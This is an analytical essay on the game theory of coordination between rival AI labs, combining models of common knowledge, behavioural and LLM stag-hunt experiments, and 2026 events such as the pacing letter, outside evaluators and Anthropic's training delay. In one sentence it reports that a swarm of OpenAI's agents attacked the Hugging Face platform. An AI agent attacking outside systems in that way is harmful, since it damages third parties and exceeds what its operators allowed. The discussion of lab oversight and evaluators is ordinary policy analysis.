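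The theorem still holds if some labs can follow the induction to its end, provided they know how common such labs are. In Strzalecki's payoffs L is twice G, and cooperation survives if fewer than a third of players can reason through unlimited steps. With G at 4 and L at 6, the same argument puts the threshold at 40%. Below it, an unlimited lab thinks there is more than a 60% chance that its rival is limited and will restrain after enough messages, so it can restrain too.

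Limited depth also changes the outcome of the global game. With errors of up to 1, racing took nine steps to spread from the dominance region to a lab with an estimate of 4. If level-0 labs always restrain, only a lab at level 10 or above could race at that estimate. A level-4 lab races only if its estimate is below about 2.2. With errors of up to 0.1, racing spreads less with each step, and a level-4 lab races only below about 0.42. Better forecasts therefore protect cooperation between labs that stop after a few steps, although they made no difference to labs with unlimited depth.

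### What the least thoughtful player does

All of these results depend on how the level-0 player is assumed to behave. If it always races, a level-1 lab races in reply, a level-2 lab races because it expects both lower levels to race, and so on for every higher level. Limited depth then gives no protection against racing, however many messages arrive.

If the level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 lab restrains in the good state only if that player restrains with a probability above the critical belief. A probability of one half is enough when G is 9 but not when G is 4, which is the risk-dominance test again.

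Strzalecki also considers a level-0 player that races until it has, say, 30 messages and restrains from then on. Every higher level can then restrain after enough messages. No player is behaving foolishly, because restraint after 30 messages is a good choice if the rival does much the same. Cooperation therefore requires labs to expect that even a rival that isn't calculating would restrain after enough messages.

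### Doubting that a rival is rational

In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman (2017) instead attributes the paradoxes to the standard assumption that both players' rationality is common knowledge. He argues that real people rarely have such knowledge and that the paradoxes are evidence against assuming it.

Lederman starts with the two generals and calls a general rational if he attacks only when he believes the other will. If both are rational and commonly believe that they are, they attack only if they commonly believe that they will attack, and no exchange of messengers can create that common belief. But he proves that this conclusion no longer follows if they believe in each other's rationality through only finitely many layers, however many. He imagines generals who have never met. Each wonders whether the other is a fanatic who would attack no matter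 what happened to his soldiers, and whether the other wonders the same about him. Reassuring messages can remove the first few layers of this suspicion but not all of them, and a remaining suspicion many layers deep can make it reasonable for two sensible generals to attack.

His version of the electronic-mail game gives a numerical example. In the good state, each player gains 1 from mutual restraint. A player who restrains alone loses 2, and one message in ten is lost. One possible type of player A is irrational and restrains when its screen shows 1, although it expects to lose about 0.58 by doing so. One possible type of player B thinks there is a 60% chance that A is this type. When its own screen shows 1, this B expects to gain about 0.37 by restraining, so restraining is rational for it. Other types of A, who think they probably face this B, can then restrain when their screens show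 2, and so can types of B who are certain that A is rational. The two labs that actually meet can therefore both be rational, and sure of each other's rationality, and still cooperate because of a doubt further along the chain.

The 60% is more than he needed, since about 37% would do. Still, that is a large doubt. To see how large it must be in general, suppose both labs know that a certain share of labs would restrain whatever their screens showed. A rational lab that has sent at least one message can then restrain if the share is at least

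(2 − ε) × critical belief − (1 − ε),

where ε is the chance of losing a message. With ε at 0.01, the shares are:

| Critical belief | Share of unconditional restrainers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | None |
| 0.51 | 2% to 3% |
| 0.60 | 20% |
| 0.79 | 58% |

A slight doubt about a rival's rationality can sustain cooperation only if the payoffs almost allow it already. When G is 4 and L is 6, labs still race even if they agree that 10% of their rivals would show restraint no matter what. A smaller doubt in each lab's own view can be enough only if the labs disagree about each other, or if the doubt lies at a layer of reasoning that neither has reached.

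Takamiya and Tanaka (2006), in *Mutual Knowledge of Rationality in the Electronic Mail Game*, compare how many layers of knowledge players have about the payoffs with how many they have about each other's rationality. Rational players can cooperate in the good state only if they have more layers about the payoffs, and for some sets of beliefs that is also sufficient. This supports the common intuition that a long enough exchange of messages should make cooperation possible, because each message adds knowledge of the payoffs but not of rationality. It also means that labs that understand each other's reasoning very well need a longer exchange than labs that don't.

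Doubt about rationality can also work against cooperation. Lederman's fanatic helps cooperation because he attacks, which is the cooperative act in that story. But a lab that suspects its rival of being fanatical about winning has a reason to race. Lederman's argument shows that sensible labs could cooperate in the electronic-mail game, but it doesn't give a reason to expect that they will.

Less precise reasoning can also help players cooperate. Dulleck (2002), in *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, finds that a cooperative equilibrium returns when players skip some of the inductive steps. As a simple case, suppose lab A stops distinguishing between message counts once it reaches 10. When its screen shows 10 or more, the chance that its tenth message was lost is 1%. A lab that kept exact count and saw a 10 would put that chance at just over 50%. A can therefore be 99% sure that B's screen also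 shows 10 or more, and both can restrain. Only one of the labs has to count this way.

### People in the laboratory

Strzalecki reports an experiment by the behavioural economist Colin Camerer (2003), in which people played a version of the electronic-mail game several times with changing partners. In the early rounds very few played safe, and nobody did so after six or more messages. A model of limited depth predicts this if naive players try to cooperate. But over the rounds, people wanted more and more messages before taking the risk, and eventually more than the experiment allowed.

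Strzalecki's two possible explanations are that people learned how others in the room were playing, or that they used the extra time to think further. He adds that a known maximum number of messages makes this formally a different game. Such a cap can make cooperation possible again, so in theory Camerer's subjects didn't have to give up on it. Strzalecki also notes that subjects behaved differently in two experiments on similar coordination games, by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) and by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007), so Camerer's pattern may not be general. Lederman counts the 2004 experiment among several in which many people chose the risky, cooperative action the first time they played such a game.

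Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, replaced messages with arrival times. Two colleagues get to work ten minutes apart, between about 8:00 and 9:10, and each knows only his own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they would like to meet in the canteen for coffee. Otherwise, both should go to their offices.

Someone who arrives at 8:50 doesn't know whether his colleague arrived at 8:40 or 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both have time, but his colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and not know this. Each earlier arrival time adds a layer of knowledge about what the other knows, as each e-mail does, but no arrival time is early enough to make it common knowledge that both have time. Always going to the office is the only plan that guarantees the two will never miss each other.

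In the main experiment, 680 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played up to ten rounds in fixed pairs. Each started with a $10 bonus and lost some of it every round. Players also said how sure they were that their colleague would make the same choice. If both were very sure, each lost one cent when they met in the canteen and two cents when they both went to the offices. A player who was very sure lost $9.21 if the two made different choices.

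Always going to the office would have left each player with $9.80. The average final bonus was $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with money left. About 90% of players who arrived at 8:40 went to the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50. When one of the pair arrived at 8:50, the two went to different places almost half the time. Players' choices at 8:40 and 8:50 hardly changed over the rounds, despite continued losses.

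Afterwards Bolander and colleagues asked what time would be safe if the two could agree on one in advance. Fewer than 4% gave the right answer, that there is no such time, and about three quarters named a time between 8:30 and 8:50. When asked about the case where they themselves arrived at 8:10, 89% said it was common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00. The experimenters acknowledge that some of them may have meant "common knowledge" in its everyday sense. Even so, most people seem to stop after one to three steps of doubt and treat any further steps as settled.

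The large losses don't show that each player made a mistake. A player who went to the office while his colleague went to the canteen lost as much as the colleague did, whereas in an arms race, a lab that races while its rival restrains is safe. For a very sure player, the canteen was worth $9.20 more than the office if the colleague went there and $9.19 less if he didn't, which puts the critical belief just below 0.5. Given how others actually played, someone arriving at 8:40 could expect at least a 70% chance of finding his colleague in the canteen, so going there was the better choice. A player who understood the whole argument and went to his office alone would have made things worse for both.

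The pair lost because neither could switch to the safe plan alone. The experiment is good evidence that people stop reasoning early and are confident about where they stop, but much weaker evidence that they will keep cooperating in a game where racing is the safe choice.

### Language models in stag hunts

AI systems can follow a long induction more easily than people, and labs may come to rely on them for advice or negotiation. Several 2026 experiments had language models play stag hunts, but none used the electronic-mail game or a global game.

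Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had thirteen models play against copies of themselves, once per game and without messages. They told each model that its opponent was the same model and asked it to maximise its own reward. A score of 0 meant the pair did as well as in the worst symmetric equilibrium, and a score of 1 meant it got the best joint result. In a stag hunt, the worst symmetric equilibrium is usually the one where both play safe. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in the stag hunts. Two smaller models with published weights, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

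A player who cooperates alone lowers the joint payoff, so these scores aren't rates of cooperation. When G is 4 and L is 6, two players who each restrain half the time do worse than two who race. A score of 0.7 would require each to restrain about 91% of the time, and a score of 0.86 about 96%.

Knowing that the rival is a copy may remove much of the doubt that the pessimistic models rely on. An AI model that expects its copy to reach the same conclusion only has to work out which shared conclusion is best. The same knowledge hurt several models in games where the two players had to do different things, since copies tend to make the same choice. It also helped much less in larger groups. In coordination games between teams, with four to six players in all, most of the smaller models scored below 0. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't run the two commercial models on these games because of the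 cost.

In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking helps. Each player got 4 if both cooperated and 2 if both played safe. If only one cooperated, that player got 0 and the other got 3. G is therefore 1, L is 2 and the critical belief is 0.67. Four models each played against themselves, with instructions to be either cooperative or selfish, and neither player knew the other's instructions.

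When a cooperative player met a selfish one for a single round, a conversation in plain English reduced cooperation. Between two copies of Mistral Large, cooperation fell from about 50% without messages to 27%. It fell from above 81% to 37% for DeepSeek-V3, and dropped noticeably for GPT-4o too. Over ten rounds, the pattern varied by model. GPT-4o's mixed pairs cooperated more in the last round if they could talk, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated more with messages.

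The drop in cooperation may have been sensible. Without messages, Mistral's cooperative players almost always cooperated and its selfish ones almost never did, so the cooperative players were exploited nearly every time. If the selfish players still never cooperated once they could talk, the overall rate of 27% means the cooperative ones did so only about 54% of the time. They may have learned from the conversation whom they were dealing with. Talk can reduce cooperation in this way by correcting misplaced trust, whereas the electronic-mail game is about labs that wrongly distrust each other.

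Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, made the messages unreliable instead. Groups of up to five copies of a model played stag hunts, speaking in turn and seeing what earlier speakers had reported. Joining a hunt paid 4 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, while staying out always paid 2. The experimenters picked some agents at random and reversed their choices, both in the public record and in the outcome. The other agents weren't told which agents these were.

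In groups of five where three hunters were enough, 97% of hunts succeeded when the experimenters reversed one agent's choices, but only 12% did when they reversed four agents' choices. Most of this drop came from the reversals themselves, since reversing four agents leaves a single hunter even if all five choose to hunt. If the experimenters had carried out the models' original choices, 78% of the hunts with four agents reversed would have succeeded.

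The models' choices mostly followed the reports they saw from earlier speakers. With these payoffs, an agent should join the hunt if it thinks each of the others is more than about 39% likely to join. Liu and colleagues compared 2,852 choices with a simple rule that uses the share of earlier speakers who reported joining as that probability. The rule matched 83% of the choices, and more elaborate versions matched up to 85%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, the rule matched only about 62%.

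This rule involves no reasoning about what others believe. It describes well a player with a first-order belief and a critical belief, whom remote doubts can't deter. But these agents had instructions to help the group reach the best equilibrium, and an agent working for one lab wouldn't normally have such instructions.

### Whether deeper reasoners cooperate less

The unravelling argument predicts that, under certain conditions, players should demand more messages. In the worst-case table, each extra level of reasoning can raise the number a lab demands. Camerer's subjects did come to demand more messages, though not necessarily because they were reasoning more deeply.

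Bolander and colleagues also tested 122 students at the Technical University of Denmark, who played up to 30 rounds without being paid for their results. Eighty of them were taking a course on artificial intelligence and multi-agent systems and had already studied how people reason about other minds. These 80 students lost an average of $0.83 of their notional bonus per round, compared with $1.59 for the online players. They switched from canteen to office more sharply around 8:50, but no earlier, and were the group most confident that others would do the same. More training made them better at coordinating on a cut-off but didn't lead them to abandon the canteen.

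Sinishaw and colleagues found no trend with size among the language models. DeepSeek-R1 14B, which is built to reason at length before answering, averaged between 0.13 and 0.42 across the two-player games, depending on the number of actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged between 0.77 and 1. This difference doesn't establish that more capable models cooperate more, because the commercial models differ from the others in many ways besides depth of reasoning, and the experiment didn't measure how many steps any model took.

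A more basic problem is that none of the stag hunts given to language models included a circumstance in which racing was best whatever the rival did. Every model saw the same payoffs and, except where the prompts left this implicit, knew that its rival did too. The unravelling argument therefore cannot start, and perfect reasoners could play either equilibrium. A high rate of cooperation in these games is not evidence for or against the argument.

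An experiment could test this by giving a model the electronic-mail game and varying the number on the screen, how much the model could reason before answering, and what it knew about its rival. If depth alone mattered, a model allowed more reasoning would race at higher numbers against any rival. On Strzalecki's account, it would do so only when it expected the rival to reason deeply too.

That difference matters for labs that take advice from AI systems. A lab whose adviser can follow the induction to its end may still choose restraint if it thinks its rival's leaders will trust a long run of confirmations. If both labs have such advisers, and each knows that the other follows the advice, the share of rivals without a limit is close to 100% instead of below 40%. The original proof then applies if the advisers also treat each other's rationality as common knowledge. But two labs that consult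 the same model might reason as the copies in these experiments did and settle on the result that is best for both.

### From students and prompts to companies and governments

Bolander's players had at most ten dollars to lose in real money, whereas a lab may think it could lose its independence. Larger losses raise the critical belief, which can stop shallow thinkers from cooperating. In the stag hunts with language models and the canteen game, the critical belief for two players was between 0.5 and 0.67. The critical beliefs of AI rivals may lie well outside that range.

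We also don't know whether a company would reason like a student in the first round or in the last. A negotiated slowdown of AI development is new, and Strzalecki suggests that limited depth matters most in games that people haven't played before. But a company has months to prepare, and its lawyers and strategists are employed to consider what the other side might be thinking. If Camerer's subjects grew cautious because they had more time to think, a company might be that cautious from the start. If they grew cautious because they saw how others played, a company would begin with more trust and lose it only after disappointments.

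Members of a company or government may also differ in how many steps of doubt they reason through. The leaders may be willing to rely on a rival's word after a few reassurances, while one department insists on asking what happens if the last reassurance never arrived. Whether the organisation acts like its most trusting member or its most suspicious one depends on who has a veto. A single student or prompted model doesn't face this problem.

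The experiments transfer least well to AI companies on what a player does by default, which is the point that matters most to the theory. People who arrive early at work and like coffee go to the canteen without thinking. Language models with instructions to help the group join the hunt. A cautious player can rely on these defaults, because even a rival that hasn't thought about the matter will probably cooperate. An AI company that hasn't thought about its rivals' intentions is more likely to carry on at full speed, because its budgets and release schedules are already set for that pace. If rivals expect this of each other, their reasoning starts from a level-0 player that races, and they will race whether they stop after a few steps or complete the induction.

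## What AI rivals can make public

If rivals expect an AI company to carry on at full speed, it can try to change that expectation publicly. In 2026, staff and heads of AI companies signed a letter, published essays and promised to admit inspectors, and by the end of November one company had delayed its next model. How well these acts can substitute for common knowledge depends partly on how much of the labs' evidence is public.

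### Why public news carries extra weight

Financial markets often seem to overreact when central bankers state the obvious. Morris and Shin explain that a trader who cares what other traders will do learns the content of an announcement and also that everyone else has just heard it.

The same thing happens between two labs. In the earlier game, where x is the danger of racing, a lab that restrains itself gets x if its rival also does and x − 10 if its rival races. A lab that races gets 0. When labs have only private estimates of x, each races if its estimate is below 5 and restrains itself if its estimate is above 5. Now suppose both labs also read a published forecast of x, and each knows the other has read it.

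Each lab's best estimate is now an average of the forecast and its private estimate, weighted by their precision, which is one divided by the variance of the errors. Let α be the precision of the forecast and β that of each private estimate, with normally distributed errors. A lab at the cutoff, k, is indifferent between racing and restraint, which requires k to equal ten times the chance that its rival races. With private estimates alone that chance is one half, so k is 5. If the forecast, y, is below k, a lab at the cutoff must have a private estimate above the forecast, and it should suspect that its rival's is lower than its own. The chance that the rival races then becomes

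Φ(√γ × (k − y)), where γ = α²(α + β) / (β(α + 2β)),

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

If the forecast is 4 with a standard error of 1, and the private estimates have standard errors of 0.1, the cutoff rises from 5 to about 5.39. With a forecast of 3, it would be about 5.78. The one-point drop in the forecast lowers a lab's best estimate by only about 0.01, because the lab gives its private estimate a hundred times as much weight as the forecast. But the drop raises the cutoff by 0.39, about forty times as much, because each lab also allows for the forecast's effect on the other lab, and for the other lab doing the same.

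A more precise forecast can also bring back several outcomes. Whatever the forecast, there is only one cutoff as long as

γ ≤ 2π/(L + G)².

This is Morris and Shin's precision condition, adjusted for the size of the payoffs. L + G is always 10 in this game, so the limit is about 0.063. The condition holds only if the private estimates are accurate enough compared with the forecast:

| Standard error of the public forecast | Largest private error that leaves a single outcome |
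|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 |

Each time the forecast's error halves, private estimates have to be nearly four times as accurate to keep up.

Suppose instead that both kinds of error are 1. If the forecast is between about 2.5 and 7.5, there are two stable outcomes. In one, the labs restrain unless their best estimate is close to 0, and in the other they race unless it is close to 10. Two labs that would have raced on private estimates of 4 can therefore restrain after a public forecast of 4, although they have learned nothing new about the danger. They can still race, since the theory doesn't determine which outcome they will reach.

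Bad public news has as strong an effect as good news. If the forecast is below 2.5, the only equilibrium is for both labs to race. Without a forecast, two labs whose own tests put x at 9 would both restrain. A public forecast of 2 lowers their best estimates to 5.5, which is still above the cutoff that applies without a forecast. Both race anyway, because each knows the other has read it.

### The letter, the essay and the president

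In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

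His phrase is close to the technical meaning. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all signed. Each may already have worried about a race, but now each could see that the others worried too, and that the others could see this. So the letter reduced doubt about the danger, but it did more to reduce doubt about whether rivals recognised it.

The statement established less than the number of names suggests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signatories don't agree with each other. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, and signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Signing takes little sacrifice, the employees' comments were personal, and no company promised anything. None of the first twenty people listed works for a Chinese developer.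 The signatories also publicised that every company is under pressure not to slow down alone, which is a reason to race. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. A reader who believed him would conclude that rivals saw the danger and would race anyway.

Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), took up the letter's title and gave two reasons for a slowdown. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei proposed that each company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

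Huamani and Chan report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would admit them too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also said that development should slow. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* lists OpenAI, Google and xAI as the companies whose leaders agreed with Amodei, but not Mark Zuckerberg's Meta. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump among those who disagreed.

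These replies are cheap talk, mostly about motive. Martin thinks the companies see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if assurance would be enough for them to slow down, they are in an assurance game, where public statements can at least point to the better outcome.

Trump's opposition to a slowdown has the opposite effect. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Trump's position makes that support less likely and signals to each lab that the government won't stop a rival that races. This gives every lab more reason to doubt its rivals' conduct, even if all the labs have been sincere. In early November, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) still described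 his administration as encouraging AI companies to police themselves.

### The accord and the hotline

In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Each company could see the others sign the same text, including Meta and Nvidia, which had not joined the call for a slower pace. The accord is about future conduct, and a company gives up nothing until it lets an auditor in. Chinese developers did not sign, and neither did the Canadian lab Cohere, whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had objected to rules written by a handful of powerful labs in one country.

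Two of the signatories have since brought in evaluators, Anthropic in October and OpenAI in November. OpenAI linked its arrangement to the accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noted that it didn't mention Altman's stronger September pledge of employee-level access. Rivals can agree on a public text that still lets each of them do less than it had promised alone.

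The United States and China have a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September along with encouragement for further cooperation. Amodei (2026) welcomed both in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. The hotline can help with mistakes, because in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model a misread action does lasting damage only when the two sides don't both know about the error. For example, a Chinese company's agents might attack an American network by accident. A call explaining this could stop Washington from treating the attack as government policy, provided that Washington believed it. The hotline can't show whether either country is holding back. Using it also has a small drawback, since reporting an accident means admitting a weakness. The hotline connects governments, although companies run the systems most likely to cause incidents.

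### A delay that costs something

In the same November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building the model. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on the capabilities of the next one.

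Rivals learn more from a delay than from an announcement if an ambitious lab would be less willing to copy the delay. Suppose a rival's restraint raises any lab's payoff by 4. If a six-week delay lowers the payoff by 1 for a lab that wants to share, and by 5 for a lab that wants to win because it uses up most of that lab's lead, only the first lab would delay to win its rival's trust. But if the delay lowers the ambitious lab's payoff by only 3, that lab would delay too, and the rival would learn nothing about motive.

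The gaps between labs suggest that a six-week pause is a real sacrifice for Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account of the essay, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the lost time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Rivals can therefore reasonably infer that Anthropic will give up some speed now, but not that it will give up a decisive lead later.

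No other lab took part in the delay. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. They gave up nothing by proposing this. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, recorded that OpenAI had released two new models in November, and Freedom Bunker counted four Gemini 4 models from Google since the middle of October. Releases don't prove that a lab is training faster, because it may time a release for other reasons. But everyone sees them, and a lab wondering whether to copy Anthropic could take them as a sign that the others would not.

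### What inspectors can show

Inspectors can report how a lab behaves, which an announcement can't establish. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, except that Anthropic may redact certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

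OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its terms are tighter. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and choose which staff Apollo speaks to, while Transluce can see only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. OpenAI says that assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished models where their evaluation needs them, so the arrangement still offers much more than a press statement would.

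The most informative inspection so far began before either arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data and staff interviews. The Indian Express reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

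A rival learns from this that Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down. It can't learn why, because a lab that wanted to win and a lab that feared nobody else would slow down would both have gone faster. But rivals that can watch each other's conduct need less trust in each other's motives. In the pacing model, a leader that could see whether its rival was slowing down needed only 17% confidence to try slowing down itself. If labs publish inspection results every few months, each needs to trust its rival only until the next report.

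Who else sees the results matters as much as what they contain. If METR told OpenAI privately that Anthropic was holding back, and told Anthropic privately that OpenAI was, each would know how the other was behaving but not whether the other had been similarly reassured. Anthropic would have to consider that OpenAI might still be suspicious and about to speed up. If METR published both findings together, each lab would know what the other had been told. METR is well placed to do this because it now works inside both companies, although its access at OpenAI is narrower than it had proposed.

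Published findings also help labs judge the danger. Each one makes the shared evidence more precise, which makes it more likely that restraint is a possible outcome as well as racing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

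The evidence most likely to convince a rival can also help it race. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted, in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Rivals must therefore decide how far to trust METR. If a lab thinks there is a 70% chance that a rival is holding back when METR says so, that is enough for the lab to hold back too if its critical belief is 0.6, but not if it is 0.79, as in the thousandfold example.

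Even reliable news can have mixed effects. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's report led many readers to expect powerful AI sooner (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors). A lab that took the report as a warning would have more reason to restrain itself, while one that took it as news about Anthropic would have more reason to fear falling behind. Because the report was public, each lab also had to guess how its rivals had read it.

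### Measures that rivals could share

Labs could avoid some of this ambiguity by agreeing on a number to publish. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) describes the proposal, in which labs would agree not to go below a set score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI published its own figures, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. Pachocki did not name a first threshold, and rivals would have to trust each other's numbers. He also conceded that perplexity doesn't directly track the tasks people care about. Better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score, so a lab could respect the limit and still pull ahead.

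Publishing scores can also push close rivals to cut corners if small leads are decisive, as in the models of technology races. A limit on the score is safer than a ranking, because a lab at the limit gains nothing under the agreement from being slightly ahead.

Measuring the inputs to AI development avoids part of this problem. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company cuts the share it spends on making models more capable from 64% to 19%, and moves the freed computing power mainly to serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay rapid AI-driven progress by about a year, which they consider too short on its own. The auditor would report conduct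 that a rival could match, without revealing the research behind it. A lab could still use its allowed computing power more efficiently, so rivals would still have some doubt about its speed, but probably less than they have now.

### The sceptical reading

Several critics think the calls for restraint are competitive tactics. Gomez argued that companies with aligned commercial interests shouldn't write the rules for the whole industry under an exemption from antitrust law. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, similarly argued that rules only the largest labs can afford to follow would shut out everyone else. The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before the essay, and raised $81.3 billion.

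*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the harshest case against inspection. METR has admitted that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and that presenting it as a check looks like an attempt to evade real oversight. Gyges wrote this in September, and METR's findings in November were awkward for Anthropic. That counts against the idea that METR would protect the company, but Anthropic still controlled the redactions. OpenAI's narrower terms fit Gyges's sceptical view better.

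Another criticism is that Anthropic's example may encourage racing. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that responsible practices are possible and others copy them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to race to lead by example, so its rivals copy the racing as well as the safety practices. In terms of the game, Anthropic is sending two public signals at once, and rivals may give more weight to the racing because it threatens them.

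Even if Anthropic's motive is selfish, though, a rival deciding whether to slow down may still be able to rely on it. If Anthropic gains commercially from a slower, regulated industry, it has its own reasons to prefer mutual restraint, and a rival can rely on its restraint without believing in its virtue. But Anthropic might stop holding back once the rules no longer favoured it. A company that expects the rules to shut it out also gains less from mutual restraint, and may gain nothing.

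### What rivals can do without common knowledge

Rivals don't need to wait until they are sure of each other. They can divide a slowdown into steps. With the smaller gain, a single choice requires 60% confidence. Suppose instead that the labs make ten successive choices, each with a tenth of the gain and a tenth of the loss, and that each can see what the other did before choosing again. If a rival that restrains at first would go on restraining, a lab that restrains first stands to gain 4 in total. If the rival races, the lab loses only 0.6 before it starts racing too. It needs a confidence of just

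0.6/(0.6 + 4) ≈ 0.13.

A rival that meant to win could restrain itself for nine steps and race at the tenth, but by then the lab would have gained 3.6 and would lose only 0.6. Anthropic's six weeks could be a first step of this kind if other labs reciprocated. The method fails if one step can decide the whole race, or if a lab finds out too late that its rival has stopped restraining itself.

A law could reduce how much AI labs need to trust each other. Amodei now wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next one, because a single lab that ignored voluntary rules could endanger everyone. Each lab would then only need to believe that the government would enforce the rule on its rivals. Le Pogam objects that nothing in the plan keeps the regulator honest, and American law doesn't bind Chinese labs.

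Some restraint may not depend on China's agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and techniques. If American labs held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have older models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. If so, L, the loss from restraining alone, is smaller than it looks, and restraint requires less confidence in China. The estimate applies better to delayed releases than to limits on computing power, because those limits would use up part of the lead.

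Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that this would be enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. He wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.
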